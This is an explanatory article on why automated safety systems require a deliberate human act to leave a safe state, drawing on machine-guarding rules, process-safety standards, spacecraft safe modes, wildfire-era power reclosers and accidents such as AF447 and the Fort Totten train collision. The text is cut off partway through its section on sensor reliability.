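# Human Confirmation Gates on Safety-Critical Automated Decisions

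## What is a human confirmation gate?

A human confirmation gate is a design rule that prevents an automated system from completing a given step until a person deliberately acts. The step considered here is leaving a safe state, the condition a system enters to prevent harm. For example, a press stops, a fuel valve closes, or a crowd leaves a building. Automated systems often enter safe states on their own, but a gate requires a person to confirm the exit.

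A worker opens the hinged guard on a factory press to free a jammed part, and a switch on the hinge cuts the power and stops the ram. Closing the guard afterward does not restart the press. Someone has to start it at the control panel. According to J. J. Keller's *Machine Guarding*, a guide to American workplace rules, the machine cannot start while the guard is off, and putting the guard back should not start it either. Under the woodworking rule in the U.S. Forest Service's *Woodworking Machinery Requirements*, a saw stopped by a power outage must not restart by itself when the electricity returns, if that could injure the operator.

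Closing the guard should not by itself restart the press, even though that would save the worker a walk, because a closed guard is evidence only that the guard is closed. That may be nearly enough on a small press, but it isn't in a fenced enclosure that people can walk into, because someone could still be inside.

At the Ajin USA car-parts plant in Cusseta, Alabama, welding robots work inside such enclosures, which the plant calls cells. Opening a cell's gate cuts off the robots, and the plant's written rules required everyone going in to hang a personal padlock on the gate to keep it open. On June 18, 2016, a sensor fault stopped a machine in one cell. According to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Decision and Order*, supervisors and operators walked in to fix it without hanging locks. The cell presumably looked safe to them because the machine had stopped, but nothing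 ensured that it would stay stopped. A robot arm started moving and crushed a 20-year-old operator who was standing a foot and a half from her supervisor. She died the next morning. The robot "restarted abruptly", according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Hyundai, Kia parts maker, Joon LLC failed to protect workers from crushing* (2023). Whatever caused the restart, the company admitted in a plea agreement that the machinery could not have energized if the workers had followed the lock procedure.

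### From running to restarted

A latch is logic that holds a system in its safe state by keeping the stop in force after its trigger has gone. With a latch, the system has a sequence of five states instead of just "on" and "off".

| State | Condition of the system | What leads to the next state | Who or what makes the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Normal operation | A reading crosses a limit, or a guard opens | The machine |
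| Tripped | In the safe state, with the trigger still present | The trigger goes away | The machine registers it, often after a person has made a repair |
| Ready to reset | Trigger gone, latch still holding | A deliberate reset | A person |
| Reset | Latch off, nothing moving, start command now possible | A separate start command | Usually a person |
| Restarted | Operating again, with the automatic trip back on guard | | |

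A light curtain illustrates the unfamiliar middle stage, in which the system is ready to reset but waits for a person. The curtain sends rows of light beams across the opening of a machine, and the machine stops when a hand breaks a beam. Omron's *What is a manual reset?* describes a setting in which the curtain is ready to reset once every beam is clear again, but its outputs stay off until someone applies the reset.

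The last two moves appear in *5.2.2 Manual reset function*, a clause of the machine-safety standard ISO 13849-1 that circulates on the engineers' forum PLCTalk. The reset cancels the stop command but must not set anything moving by itself. It only puts the control system in a condition to accept a start command, which is a further act. (The clause calls for a manual reset only where the risk assessment indicates one, so a designer can argue for doing without.)

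Problems arise when a designer merges neighboring states. If the reset works while the trigger is still present, "tripped" and "ready to reset" are in effect the same state, and an operator can cancel the stop while the guard is still open.

If a safety system treats "ready to reset" as "reset", it releases itself as soon as the trigger clears. Ed Marszal, who runs the process-safety consultancy Kenexis, explains the danger in a podcast using the example of a fired heater, a furnace that burns fuel gas. The gas pressure climbs too high, and the safety system closes the fuel valves. If the gauge is downstream of those valves, the pressure it measures drops because they have closed. Without a latch, that drop would signal the system to reopen them. Whatever raised the pressure may still be there, and gas would flow back into a furnace whose burners have gone out. Marszal is discussing IEC 61511,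 the standard for safety systems in the process industries, which requires the process to stay in the safe state until a reset unless the system's written safety requirements provide otherwise.

The last merger, of reset with restart, is the easiest to overlook. A person presses "reset" to confirm that the area is safe and "start" to make the machine move. If one button does both, someone who only meant to clear a light on the panel starts the ram. Designers still combine the two, and Marszal mentions start buttons that also perform the reset. That seems reasonable when the person pressing "start" has already checked the area, but much less so when someone else did the checking.

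Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, someone must voluntarily operate a control to restart a machine after a stoppage, whatever the cause. However, a machine in automatic mode may restart without human intervention if this does not lead to a hazardous situation.

### Acknowledging, silencing, resetting, restarting, giving the all-clear

Suppose a gas detector in a pump room sounds an alarm and trips the pump. An operator in the control room acknowledges the alarm, which records that someone has noticed it. The operator may also silence the horn, which changes nothing in the pump room. Once the gas reading has dropped, someone resets the trip, which releases the latch so that the pump can accept a command. Starting the pump is the restart. Someone with the authority to do so gives the all-clear, which tells staff that the gas has gone and they may go back in.

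Acknowledging and silencing require no judgment about the gas, but the other three do. A false all-clear is a declaration, by a person or a machine, that a hazard is over while it is still present. For example, a supervisor might send the staff back in because the horn has stopped, even though the gas is still there.

The labels on real equipment do not distinguish between these acts. Fortress Safety's *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely*, from a maker of machine guards, deals with enclosures so large that the operator at the outer panel cannot see every corner. The remedy is a second button inside. The person inside checks that nobody is behind the machinery, presses the inner button, leaves, and completes the reset at the outer one within a time limit. The inner button is usually called an "acknowledgment pushbutton", although pressing it is half of a reset and requires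 judgment that acknowledging an alarm does not.

"Trip" is even more confusing because its meaning varies by industry. In process plants and reactors, a trip is the automatic move *into* the safe state when a measured value crosses a limit. In the American rules for power presses, as reproduced in Chan Robles' *29 C.F.R. Subpart O*, the tripping mechanism starts a stroke. The rules also use "single stroke reset" for the part that prevents a second stroke while the operator is still holding the control. Anyone comparing a press accident report with a refinery accident report has to account for these differences in terminology.

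### False alarms and false "clears"

A false positive is a report of a hazard that does not exist, and a false negative is a report of no hazard when one is present. When the decision is whether to enter a safe state, a false positive stops a healthy machine, and a false negative leaves the machine running despite the hazard. When the decision is whether to leave the safe state, a false positive keeps the machine idle longer than necessary. If a controller or a person acts on a false negative, the machine leaves the safe state while the hazard is still present.

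*Guidelines for Application and Use of Interlock Safety Devices* (1981), a study for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), describes an accident that illustrates such a reading. In 1967 a man was working at a press that was supposed to cycle only with all its palm buttons down, which keeps hands away from the ram. He was pressing only the right-hand button, but the casing of the switch behind the left-hand button had broken, and the press cycled while his left hand was beneath the ram. The controls had in effect registered a hand on the left-hand button when there was none. NIOSH warns designers about such failures, which can stay hidden until someone needs the device to work.

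Nothing has to break, though. The gauge on the fired heater measured the pressure correctly, but low pressure behind a closed valve doesn't show whether the valve can safely open.

A "clear" reading also deserves less trust just after a trip than before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses a real hazard one time in a hundred and never gives a false alarm. In ordinary running, the hazard is present one moment in ten thousand, so the chance that it is there despite a "clear" reading is about one in a million. If the hazard is still there half the time in the minutes after a genuine trip, the same reading from the same detector leaves a chance of about one in a hundred. The chance is higher because the trip is a good reason to think that something is wrong, and a single "clear" does not outweigh it.

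### Easy to enter, hard to leave

The system enters a safe state automatically because people may react too slowly, but a person must decide when to leave it because leaving by mistake restores the hazard.

The first half is less controversial. In a 2026 consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation wants designers to minimize the need for people to intervene at short notice. A nuclear standard in GlobalSpec's catalog requires designers to provide automatic protection or change the design unless an operator would have enough time to respond. Operators may also fail to take the correct action. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive for sites with major accident hazards, gives the typical chance of this failure as one in ten each time action is needed, and one in a hundred at best, where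 the site has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

That figure is a reason for some caution about the second half too, since the person confirming the exit from the safe state is also human. But it describes someone who has to respond to a demand, often under time pressure. The person at the exit can usually take longer, look again, or fetch a colleague, and can leave the machine off if in doubt. An unnecessary hour in the safe state typically means lost production, while a mistaken exit can kill someone. When waiting is dangerous because the stopped system was cooling or ventilating something, staying in the safe state can be the greater risk.

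HSE advises that trips should not normally reset themselves unless someone has made an adequate case for it. NIOSH found that no firm rule could cover every application, so it recommends choosing manual reset when in doubt. This is partly because a worker who must act deliberately to restore the energy knows it is back, whereas an automatic reset may restore it unexpectedly.

HSE allows one kind of protection, the interlock, to release without a manual reset. It uses the term for a protection that prevents a dangerous command from taking effect, such as one that keeps a vessel's lid from opening under pressure. The interlock releases once the pressure is gone. This is consistent with the asymmetry because the lid stays shut until a person chooses to open it, whereas a trip that resets itself may not leave such a choice to a person.

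### Approval gates and stop controls

Two other arrangements also give a person some control over an automated system. An approval gate makes the system wait for a person's agreement before it takes certain actions. A stop control lets a person halt the system. The quickest way to tell all three apart is by what happens if nobody acts.

If nobody responds, a system with an exit gate stays in its safe state. With a stop control, the system keeps running, so the control protects people only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time. With an approval gate, the action does not happen. That is the gate's purpose when the action is risky, but holding back a safety trip would be dangerous because the press would keep running while it waited for someone to click "yes".

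For nuclear plants, the principle in ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* is that operators "cannot negate a correct safety system action but can initiate safety system functions". People may add to the protection and may not take it away. (The word "correct" carries a lot of weight there, since somebody has to judge whether the action was correct.)

A single device can serve as both stop control and exit gate. Under the EU regulation, an emergency stop button must keep its stop command in force until someone specifically releases it, and releasing it must only permit a restart, never cause one. Pressing the button stops the machine, and releasing it is the first step through the exit gate. Remote supervisors of self-driving machinery have a similar double role. They may stop the machine, start it or send it to a safe position, but only when they can see its movements and working area,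 directly or through a device.

Approval gates and exit gates can also share a button. The EU rule on voluntary starting applies to both the first start of the morning and a restart after a trip, and the operator may press the same control for each. But after a trip there is a particular reason to think someone could get hurt, and the operator needs to find out whether that reason still applies before pressing the control.

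## When should a controller be barred from ending a safe state it entered?

It is risky for a safety trip to work like a household thermostat, with one sensor and one limit governing both the stop and the restart. The trip may remove the reading that caused it, or nobody may know yet why it happened. Someone may be standing where the controller cannot detect them. The sensor that reports "clear" may be the part that broke. Some restarts also do harm that nobody can undo.

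### When the trip clears its own trigger

In an example with invented numbers, the fired heater's controller shuts the fuel valves when the gas pressure goes above 30 pounds per square inch (psi). A regulator upstream has failed, so the supply is at 45 psi. The gauge is between the valves and the burners.

1. The gauge reads 45, and the valves shut.
2. The gas left in the pipe runs out through the burners, the flames die, and the gauge drops to nearly zero.
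3. The reading is now below 30, so a controller without a latch opens the valves.
4. The regulator is still broken. The pressure climbs back to 45, and the valves shut again.

On the Kenexis podcast, Marszal calls this a "vicious cycle". The shut valves cause the low reading, so it gives no information about the regulator.

A delay before reopening would only slow the cycle. Moving the gauge upstream of the valves would stop it, because the gauge would keep reading 45. But even a normal supply pressure wouldn't show how much unburned gas had collected in the furnace. Marathon Petroleum has high- and low-pressure interlocks on all its fired heaters to guard against ruptured tubes and explosions of that gas, a company engineer explains in *Question 33*, from AFPM, an American refiners' association. Best practice is to purge the furnace before a restart, for example with air or steam, although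 Marszal admits that some "hot rodders" skip it.

Leaving a safe state can also bring back the condition that triggered it. Emerson's *Safety Manual for Fisher 377 Trip Valve* warns that if the regulator feeding the valve is too small, the supply pressure can droop, trip the valve again and begin a "trip-reset cycle". Presumably the reset causes the droop, because moving the equipment uses air.

Some trips prevent the condition that triggered them from clearing. When the flow through a fired heater drops too low, the safety system generally stops the pump as well as the fuel. The flow then cannot recover until the pump runs, so a controller that required normal flow before a restart would never allow one. In all these cases, readings taken after a trip partly reflect the effects of the trip itself.

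### What the controller cannot find out

A trip shows that a measured value crossed a limit, but not why. A high fuel-gas pressure reading might come from a failed regulator, a valve in the wrong position, or a faulty gauge, and each needs a different fix. After a trip, Marszal expects the operators to find out whether the pressure really was high, what caused it, and whether a restart is safe. A controller that restarts as soon as the reading returns to normal skips these checks, and the hazard will return if its cause remains.

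A trip also makes it more likely that somebody is in the danger zone, because people go in to fix what stopped. The Ajin operator was inside the robot cell for that reason. The gate switch and the faulty sensor can return to normal while someone is still inside.

A false sensor reading can also lead a controller to end a safe state wrongly. *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) traces the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander to a false touchdown signal produced when its landing legs unfolded. The software relied on that signal alone and shut off the engine 40 meters above the surface. Checking the altitude with the lander's radar altimeter could have prevented the shutoff. The lander was not leaving a safe state, but a controller that restarts a machine based on a single sensor runs the same risk.

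The lander also had no second attempt. Hayden and Tumer distinguish "hard" critical events, whose failure has irreversible consequences, from "soft" ones, whose failure leaves some chance of recovery. The same distinction applies to restarts. If a wrong restart only jams a conveyor again, trying one does little harm and shows whether the fault has gone. But nobody can restart a press to find out whether a person is under it, because the injury could be irreversible.

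### How sure is sure enough?

These considerations can be combined in a short calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the hazard is still there, *H* the loss from releasing the system while the hazard remains, and *W* the loss from holding the system after the hazard has gone.

Releasing costs *pH* on average. Holding costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average, because the hold is needless only if the hazard has gone. So releasing is the cheaper choice when

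*pH* < (1 − *p*)*W*.

Adding *pW* to both sides gives *p*(*H* + *W*) < *W*, and therefore

*p* < *W* / (*W* + *H*).

If a wrong release is a thousand times as bad as a needless hold, the threshold is 1/1001, or about 0.001. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 0.09. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is one-half.

The hypothetical detector in the first section misses one real hazard in a hundred, so when it reads "clear" after a genuine trip, the probability *p* that the hazard is still there is about 0.01. That is ten times the 0.001 threshold, so a controller with no other evidence should stay in the safe state. A person who goes and looks may bring *p* below the threshold, which is the reason for having a person there. Someone who presses the button without checking anything leaves *p* unchanged, so the gate only adds a delay.

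Real figures for *p* are rare, but one comes from California. In August 2021 the utility PG&E cut power to about 50,000 customers because of dry winds. According to PG&E's *PSPS Update* (2021), crews patrolled 3,200 miles of line after the wind passed and before the power came back. They found at least four cases of damage or hazards that could have sparked a wildfire if the line had been live.

That is about one for every 800 miles. On a 40-mile stretch with the same rate, the chance of at least one would be about 5%, and holding would be worthwhile if a wrong release was more than about 19 times as bad as a needless hold. *H* has to be an average here because a branch on a live wire often starts no fire. One event in a company's own press release is weak evidence, but the estimate would have to be fifty times too high for the true chance to be 0.001.

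### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats *W* as fixed, but most holds do more harm the longer they last. That increase can be uneven. For example, according to SDG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoffs*, the San Diego utility's crews cannot patrol at night, and its helicopters need winds below 35 mph.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an outage costs $20,000 an hour, a patrol takes five hours and reliably finds any damage, and energizing a damaged line costs $100 million on average. Waiting for the patrol costs $100,000, which is worth paying if *p* is above 0.001. If the wind drops at dusk and the crews have to wait twelve hours for daylight, the delay costs $340,000 in total, and the break-even point rises to 0.0034 even though nothing about the line has changed.

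Crews are also scarce, so releasing one line sooner may require holding another longer. *Co-optimization of power line shutoff and restoration under high wildfire ignition risk* (2022) therefore plans shutoffs and restorations together, with limits on the length of line that crews can inspect. The planner reruns the calculation every day with a new fire forecast. The answer still depends on the penalty the planner assigns to a power cut, which is the same quantity as *W*.

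Minimizing an average may also be the wrong goal. *Large-Scale Resilience Planning for Wildfire-Prone Electricity-System via Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2026) minimizes the worst-case ignition risk instead. That makes sense if one outcome is so bad that no number of avoided outages could make up for it, but it would be a poor fit for a conveyor.

Sometimes *W* starts near zero and grows larger than *H*. The threshold then exceeds one-half, so the controller should end the safe state even if the original hazard is probably still there.

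### When the safe state turns dangerous

An electrolyzer splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and a membrane keeps the two gases apart. If something blocks the hydrogen outlet, the pressure on that side rises and may push hydrogen through the membrane into the oxygen, forming a mixture that ignites very easily. A high-pressure trip therefore opens a vent, and the hydrogen rises into the air and disperses.

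If the vent stays open, the pressure inside keeps falling until air can flow back in. The hydrogen side then contains an explosive mixture of its own. So the controller has to close the vent again without waiting for anyone. On the Kenexis podcast, Marszal guesses that cases calling for an automatic reset make up somewhere between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand, depending on the plant. (Insulin pumps that suspend delivery and later resume by themselves follow similar reasoning, because going without insulin is dangerous as well.)

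Marszal also suggests redefining the safe state, because "vent open" was never quite what the designer wanted. If the safe state is "pressure low and vent closed", closing the vent completes the trip.

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem with IEEE 603, a standard for power plant safety systems. The standard called for deliberate operator action to return a system to normal, and during the ballot on its 1980 edition a question arose about whether this ruled out stopping a protective action automatically. Heil (1986) recounts in *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action* that the drafters changed the text to distinguish ending a protective action, which may need automatic control, from returning the system to normal.

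That distinction removes much of the apparent conflict. The electrolyzer's controller may close the vent, since leaving it open is dangerous. That doesn't mean it may start making hydrogen again, because the outlet might still be blocked and the electrolyzer can stay off with its vent shut until somebody checks. The high-pressure trip has to stay armed in the meantime, in case the pressure rises again.

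### Spacecraft that wait, and spacecraft that cannot

A spacecraft in trouble goes into safe mode. It turns its solar panels to the sun, switches off nonessential systems, and keeps its radio receiver on. In *Self-Aid in Space*, an article for the US Air Force Safety Center first published in 2010, Braun (2016) compares this to a wounded soldier who stops the bleeding and leaves the surgery to the doctors, and says the satellite should then "do nothing and await orders".

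Braun concedes that the advice is controversial, since many satellites carry sophisticated recovery software and some can diagnose and repair minor problems themselves. The argument for waiting is that no recovery software anticipates every contingency, and it may contain bugs. The onboard computer may even be the cause of the problem, which would make it ill-suited to fix it. Braun would abandon all autonomous recovery once a satellite is shedding loads to save power. This still allows a satellite to repair small faults itself, when ground controllers would have time to intervene if it made a mistake.

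NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) follows much the same practice. Morgan writes in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* that the ground team diagnoses the failure and restores normal operation even when the spacecraft has dealt with the immediate fault on its own. The diagnosis can involve comparing hundreds of telemetry items with archived data and design documents. If a fault cancels a routine command sequence, the spacecraft does not restart that sequence.

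Requiring human confirmation to leave a safe state is of little use unless the system can stay safe while it waits. JPL's design rules, in a NASA software handbook, require a safe mode that can outlast the gap between planned contacts, with 14 days as a typical figure. A missed radio pass should not become an emergency, and the spacecraft must be able to handle further faults while it waits. According to the same handbook, NASA lost the Lewis spacecraft because its safe mode had a technical flaw. The operators had relied on that unproven mode and had not monitored the spacecraft adequately.

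A spacecraft braking into orbit around a planet has only a short time to do it, and the ground may be too far away to help. A signal from the Cassini probe at Saturn took well over an hour to reach Earth. Morgan therefore describes a different rule for critical sequences, under which the spacecraft deals with the fault and then carries on by itself, and completing the event ranks above the spacecraft's safety until the event is over.

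Stopping can itself do harm in these moments. NEAR, a probe on its way to the asteroid Eros, began the burn that should have put it into orbit. Nothing was wrong with the burn, but the engine's normal start-up jolt exceeded a safety limit that engineers had set too low, and the software aborted the burn. According to Hayden and Tumer, the abort script was missing a command. The spacecraft tumbled and fired its thrusters thousands of times, wasting fuel.

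In a recent case that ended better, the European-Japanese probe BepiColombo fired its thrusters on November 21, 2026, to enter orbit around Mercury. A software glitch cut the burn short, according to ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge*. When the signal returned after a scheduled loss of contact, controllers found the probe in safe mode. It had achieved roughly 77% of the planned change in speed (Tangermann, 2026, *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks*).

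That was enough for Mercury's gravity to capture it, in an orbit of 75 hours instead of the planned 58. Emily B (2026) explains in *BepiColumbo Orbits Mercury Despite Curtailed Insertion Burn* that the shortfall mattered little because the mission had already planned many smaller burns to save fuel, and the team can adjust those to make up the difference. This flexibility was a by-product, but it suggests an alternative to autonomous recovery. Where designers can make a critical event more tolerant of interruption, an unwanted stop does less harm and the spacecraft can wait for ground controllers.

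### Power lines in ordinary weather and in fire weather

When a branch touches a power line, a device called a recloser cuts the current, waits, and switches it back on. This is an automatic exit from a safe state, like that of the heater without a latch. No fault current flows on a dead line, even if the branch is still lying on it, so the recloser can test for the branch only by restoring the power.

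Reclosing usually clears the fault. In *Discovering and Diagnosing Protection Anomalies on Distribution Systems*, Wischkaemper, Benner and colleagues (2023) cite studies in which as many as 90% of faults cleared within three reclosing attempts. They warn that these studies are decades old and may no longer hold, and they plan to check them against more than 50,000 fault sequences of their own. Reclosers are commonly set to allow four trips, then lock out and leave the line dead.

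If the 90% figure is accurate, one fault in ten outlasts all three attempts. With *p* at 0.1 for the whole sequence, automatic reclosing is the better choice as long as a wrong release does less than nine times as much harm as a needless hold. That is probably true on an ordinary day. A failed attempt causes another pulse of current and another flicker of the lights before the recloser trips again, while holding leaves everyone farther down the line without power until a crew arrives.

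In dry grass and high wind, the same pulse can start a wildfire. The branch is as likely to be on the line as before, so *p* is still 0.1, but *H* may now be thousands of times *W*.

The limit on attempts is essential even in good weather, but it can fail. Wischkaemper and colleagues documented twelve cases, at six power companies, of reclosers that kept tripping and reclosing dozens or hundreds of times, and each pulse could have started a fire. One recloser did so about 320 times in 22 minutes, six months after a run of 740. Another reached 1,100. In most of the cases, the company did not know it was happening. The researchers suspect a broken lock-out mechanism in an older, hydraulic type of recloser.

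Utilities in fire-prone areas therefore change the settings with the weather. PG&E's *Wildfire Mitigation Plan & Related Documents* describes settings that cut the power within a tenth of a second of detecting a threat. Wischkaemper and colleagues explain that such fast-trip settings also inhibit reclosing, and that utilities generally enable them only in hot, dry, windy periods. In Washington State, Snohomish County's utility has a fire setting that disables its automatic reclosers. Under a red flag warning, it adds a stricter setting called "hot line hold", which prevents any equipment from trying to reclose a circuit after a fault anywhere on it, according to The Daily Herald's *Snohomish County PUD activates fire safety protocols*.

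People then have to restore the power, as the recloser did before. PG&E aims to have a crew at every fast-trip outage within 60 minutes, according to the company's *Guidebook for Utilities* (2026). The crew checks that nothing has caught fire and patrols the line before the power returns. Wischkaemper and colleagues note that a patrol may take hours, and that the worst result is "no cause found". The company must then either energize the line without knowing what tripped it or send the crew out again.

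In one of the researchers' examples, a slowly failing cable fitting produced 79 brief pulses of current over six and a half months, all of which ended by themselves. Three happened while fast-trip settings were on, and the recloser cut off 1,900 customers. In at least one of those trips, the pulse had ended before the recloser opened, and the patrol had nothing to find. The researchers call the trip a nuisance, but it had a real cause that a crew looking for branches was unlikely to see. PG&E specially reviews any circuit that has three or more of these outages in 60 days, which can lead to repairs or different settings.

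In California, the rules now in force for PG&E are in a wildfire plan for 2026–2028. The state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety approved it on February 5, 2026, as Energy Safety (2026) announced. Utilities must also file a report after each planned safety shutoff, under orders that CPUC's *PSPS Post-Event Reports* lists. (CPUC is the state's utility regulator.)

Fast-trip outages have been harder for outsiders to track. On August 13, 2026, CPUC adopted its *Decision Adopting Unified Investor-Owned Utility Customer Reliability Report* (2026). RCRC, which represents rural California counties, had pressed for more openness about these outages. According to RCRC's summary, the large utilities must now report fast-trip outages and planned shutoffs separately, and explain how changes in the settings may have affected outage trends. These reports should give outsiders a better idea of *W*,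 which customers already bear when they lose power.

### A test for designers

Designers seldom have good numbers for *p*, *H* and *W*, but they can settle most cases without them by asking two questions. Can the system stay in its safe state indefinitely without creating a new hazard? If not, can a person respond before that hazard arrives or the chance to act has gone?

| Case | Can the safe state last? | Can a person respond in time? | Exit |
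|---|---|---|---|
| Fired heater, fuel shut off | Yes | Yes | A person resets it |
| Electrolyzer, vent open | No, air gets in | Not reliably | The vent closes automatically; a person restarts production |
| Spacecraft in cruise | Yes, typically for 14 days | Yes | The ground commands it |
| Spacecraft braking into orbit | No, it may miss the planet | No | It resumes the burn by itself |
| Power line in fire weather | Yes, though the outage has a cost | Yes, within hours | A crew patrols first |
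| Power line in ordinary weather | Yes, though the outage has a cost | Yes, within hours | Automatic, with a few attempts |

If the safe state can last, the controller should normally have no part in deciding when to end it. If it can't last but a person can respond in time, a gate is still possible, provided that somebody is on duty and the designer has settled what happens if nobody answers. A driverless taxi that stops in a traffic lane raises this problem because the stopped car is an obstruction. If the state can't last and nobody can respond in time, the exit has to be automatic, and the designer should limit it to what the new hazard requires, such as closing a vent rather than restarting a plant if that is enough.

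The last row is an exception. A dead line can stay off until a crew arrives, so by these two questions alone a person should release it. Reclosing is automatic anyway because a failed attempt does little harm, and a designer who wants the same exemption for another machine has to show that a failed restart would do little harm there too. The utilities' fire settings show that the harm can depend on the season.

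## Why can sensors alone not establish that the danger is over?

A "clear" reading is evidence that a hazard is gone only if the sensor would have given a different reading had the hazard still been present. Sensors can fail to meet this condition in at least six ways, several of which involve no malfunction.

| How the false "clear" arises | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor sticks or saturates | A common type of gas detector burns a little of the gas to measure it. In very rich gas there is too little oxygen for that, and the reading can fall toward zero. | An oxygen reading taken alongside |
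| It measures a proxy | A closed gate stands in for an empty robot cell. | Looking inside the cell |
| It is in the wrong place | Propane collects near the floor, and the detector is on the ceiling. | A handheld detector at floor level |
| It reports a command | The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island in 1979 showed the command to close the valve, which was still open. | A switch on the valve itself |
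| The software discards valid data | A computer rejects a correct reading because another reading looks implausible. | A display that distinguishes "no valid data" from "clear" |
| The data are stale | A network link fails, and the screen keeps showing the last value it received. | A time stamp on every reading |

A self-test can reveal that a detector is broken, but not that it is in the wrong place. Two accidents in June 2009 show how engineers can miss a false "clear" even after thinking carefully about sensor faults.

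### The stall warning on Air France 447

An airplane's wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. The Airbus A330 has sensors that measure the angle of attack and a loud warning that sounds when it gets too high.

On June 1, 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. According to the French air accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012), ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The stall warning later sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. The angle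 of attack settled at around 40 degrees, and no valid reading was below 35 degrees for the rest of the flight.

The warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled because the computers had rejected the angle readings. The angle sensors need enough airflow to work, so when all three airspeed readings are below 60 knots, the software treats the angle as invalid and the warning cannot sound. BEA says this rule is meant especially to prevent spurious warnings, which makes sense for an aircraft rolling slowly along a runway. In the deep stall, however, the airspeed readings also fell below 60 knots, presumably because the air no longer met the probes head-on.

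The warning also came back when the pilots correctly lowered the nose, because this raised the airspeed readings and made the angle readings valid again. At least twice, the pilot flying apparently responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

How much this mattered is disputed. Air France, which had an obvious interest in drawing attention to the aircraft, said that the misleading stops and starts had "greatly contributed" to the crew's difficulty, in a statement quoted in Occupational Health & Safety's *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (2011). An unnamed source, who referred to "our test pilots" and so was presumably at Airbus, told FlightGlobal that crews must react to the warning at once and that the cutoff came far outside the range in which airliners are meant to fly. BEA's view is between the two. The captain returned from a rest break at about the moment the warning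 stopped, and BEA said that its repeated starts and stops may have made the situation much harder for him to analyze, but that by then it was doubtless too late to recover. The false "clear" probably did not cause the crash, since the crew had already failed to respond to 54 seconds of correct warning.

It is still a good example of how a validity check can go wrong. According to FlightGlobal, BEA said that flight tests had never encountered such angles of attack and that nobody had considered them. The 60-knot rule was reasonable for every situation its designers had in mind. But it gave the crew only an alarm or silence to represent three conditions (stalled, not stalled and unknown), and the software stayed silent for "unknown" just as it did for "not stalled".

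A designer could instead keep the warning on until a valid reading shows that the angle of attack has come down. *CS 25.201 Stall demonstration*, part of the certification rules for large airplanes from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, has a similar requirement. At least in the gradual stalls it covers, a stall warning must continue until the angle of attack is back to roughly where the warning started. BEA recommended that EASA have someone review the A330's warning logic at very low measured speeds.

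Another A330 display, the flight director, came back on its own during the same emergency. It is a pair of crossbars on the pilot's screen that show which way to steer. When the airspeeds disagreed, the crossbars disappeared and the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off. The crew would have had to press a button to restore the autopilot and automatic thrust, but the crossbars reappeared whenever the readings passed the computer's checks. BEA thinks this made the crossbars more credible, because a pilot would assume they were valid again. During the stall, they indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. It is not certain that the pilot followed them, but BEA recommended a review of when the crew should have to switch them back on. Such a requirement would be a human confirmation gate for a display.

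### The stopped train near Fort Totten

Three weeks later, on June 22, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the crash to a device called a track circuit.

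The signaling system divides the track into sections. A transmitter at one end of each section sends a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. If the signal arrives, it lifts a relay, which means "vacant". A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the relay drops, which means "occupied". A cut wire or a dead transmitter would also drop the relay. The design is cautious because the system treats a section as vacant only when the receiver picks up the signal.

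Near Fort Totten, the positive signal came from stray pulses produced by the transmitter's amplifier. The pulses traveled through the metal equipment rack into the receiver, where they resembled the real signal closely enough to lift the relay. On June 16 and 17, technicians had replaced a part of the circuit and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%, well within its specification. That made the pulses strong enough to lift the relay. For the next five days the circuit failed to detect almost every train that passed over it.

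A train that the circuit failed to detect also stopped receiving speed commands, but it could often coast into the next section. On June 22, train 214 was following another train closely. It entered the faulty section at only about 25 mph and stopped inside it.

The train behind it, number 112, was running in automatic mode. At 4:56:41 p.m. its speed command dropped from 55 mph to zero. A passenger remembered the train stopping and the operator announcing that there was another train ahead. The train was then correctly in a safe state. Thirty-nine seconds later the 55 mph command returned, and the train accelerated without anyone having to confirm that the track was clear. The NTSB thinks the operator would have assumed that the train ahead had moved. She applied the emergency brake before the collision, but by the time train 214 came into full view, there was too little distance left to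 stop. The system kept sending the 55 mph command until the impact. When investigators examined the relay afterward, it still indicated that the section was vacant, although both wrecked trains were standing on it.

The software set speeds using only the current state of each section, not what had been there a moment earlier, although a train cannot vanish from the middle of a line. The system already had the information needed to treat a train's disappearance as a reason to keep the next train stopped.

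### Taking more readings

A natural response to an unreliable sensor is to read it again. Whether that helps depends on the rule for using the extra readings.

Suppose a sensor wrongly reads "clear" 2% of the time while the hazard is present. The controller polls it once a second and releases the machine at the first "clear". The chance that all 60 readings in a minute are correct is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%, so the chance of a wrong release within the minute is

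1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70.

The controller checks the sensor repeatedly and releases the machine at the first all-clear reading, so it releases the machine wrongly in most cases even if the sensor is right 98% of the time.

Requiring several "clear" readings in a row fixes this if the errors are independent. The chance that five particular readings are all wrong is 0.02⁵, about three in a billion. A run of five could begin at any of 56 points in the minute, so the chance of a false run in that minute is less than one in five million. Over twelve hours of polling, the chance is still only about 1 in 7,400.

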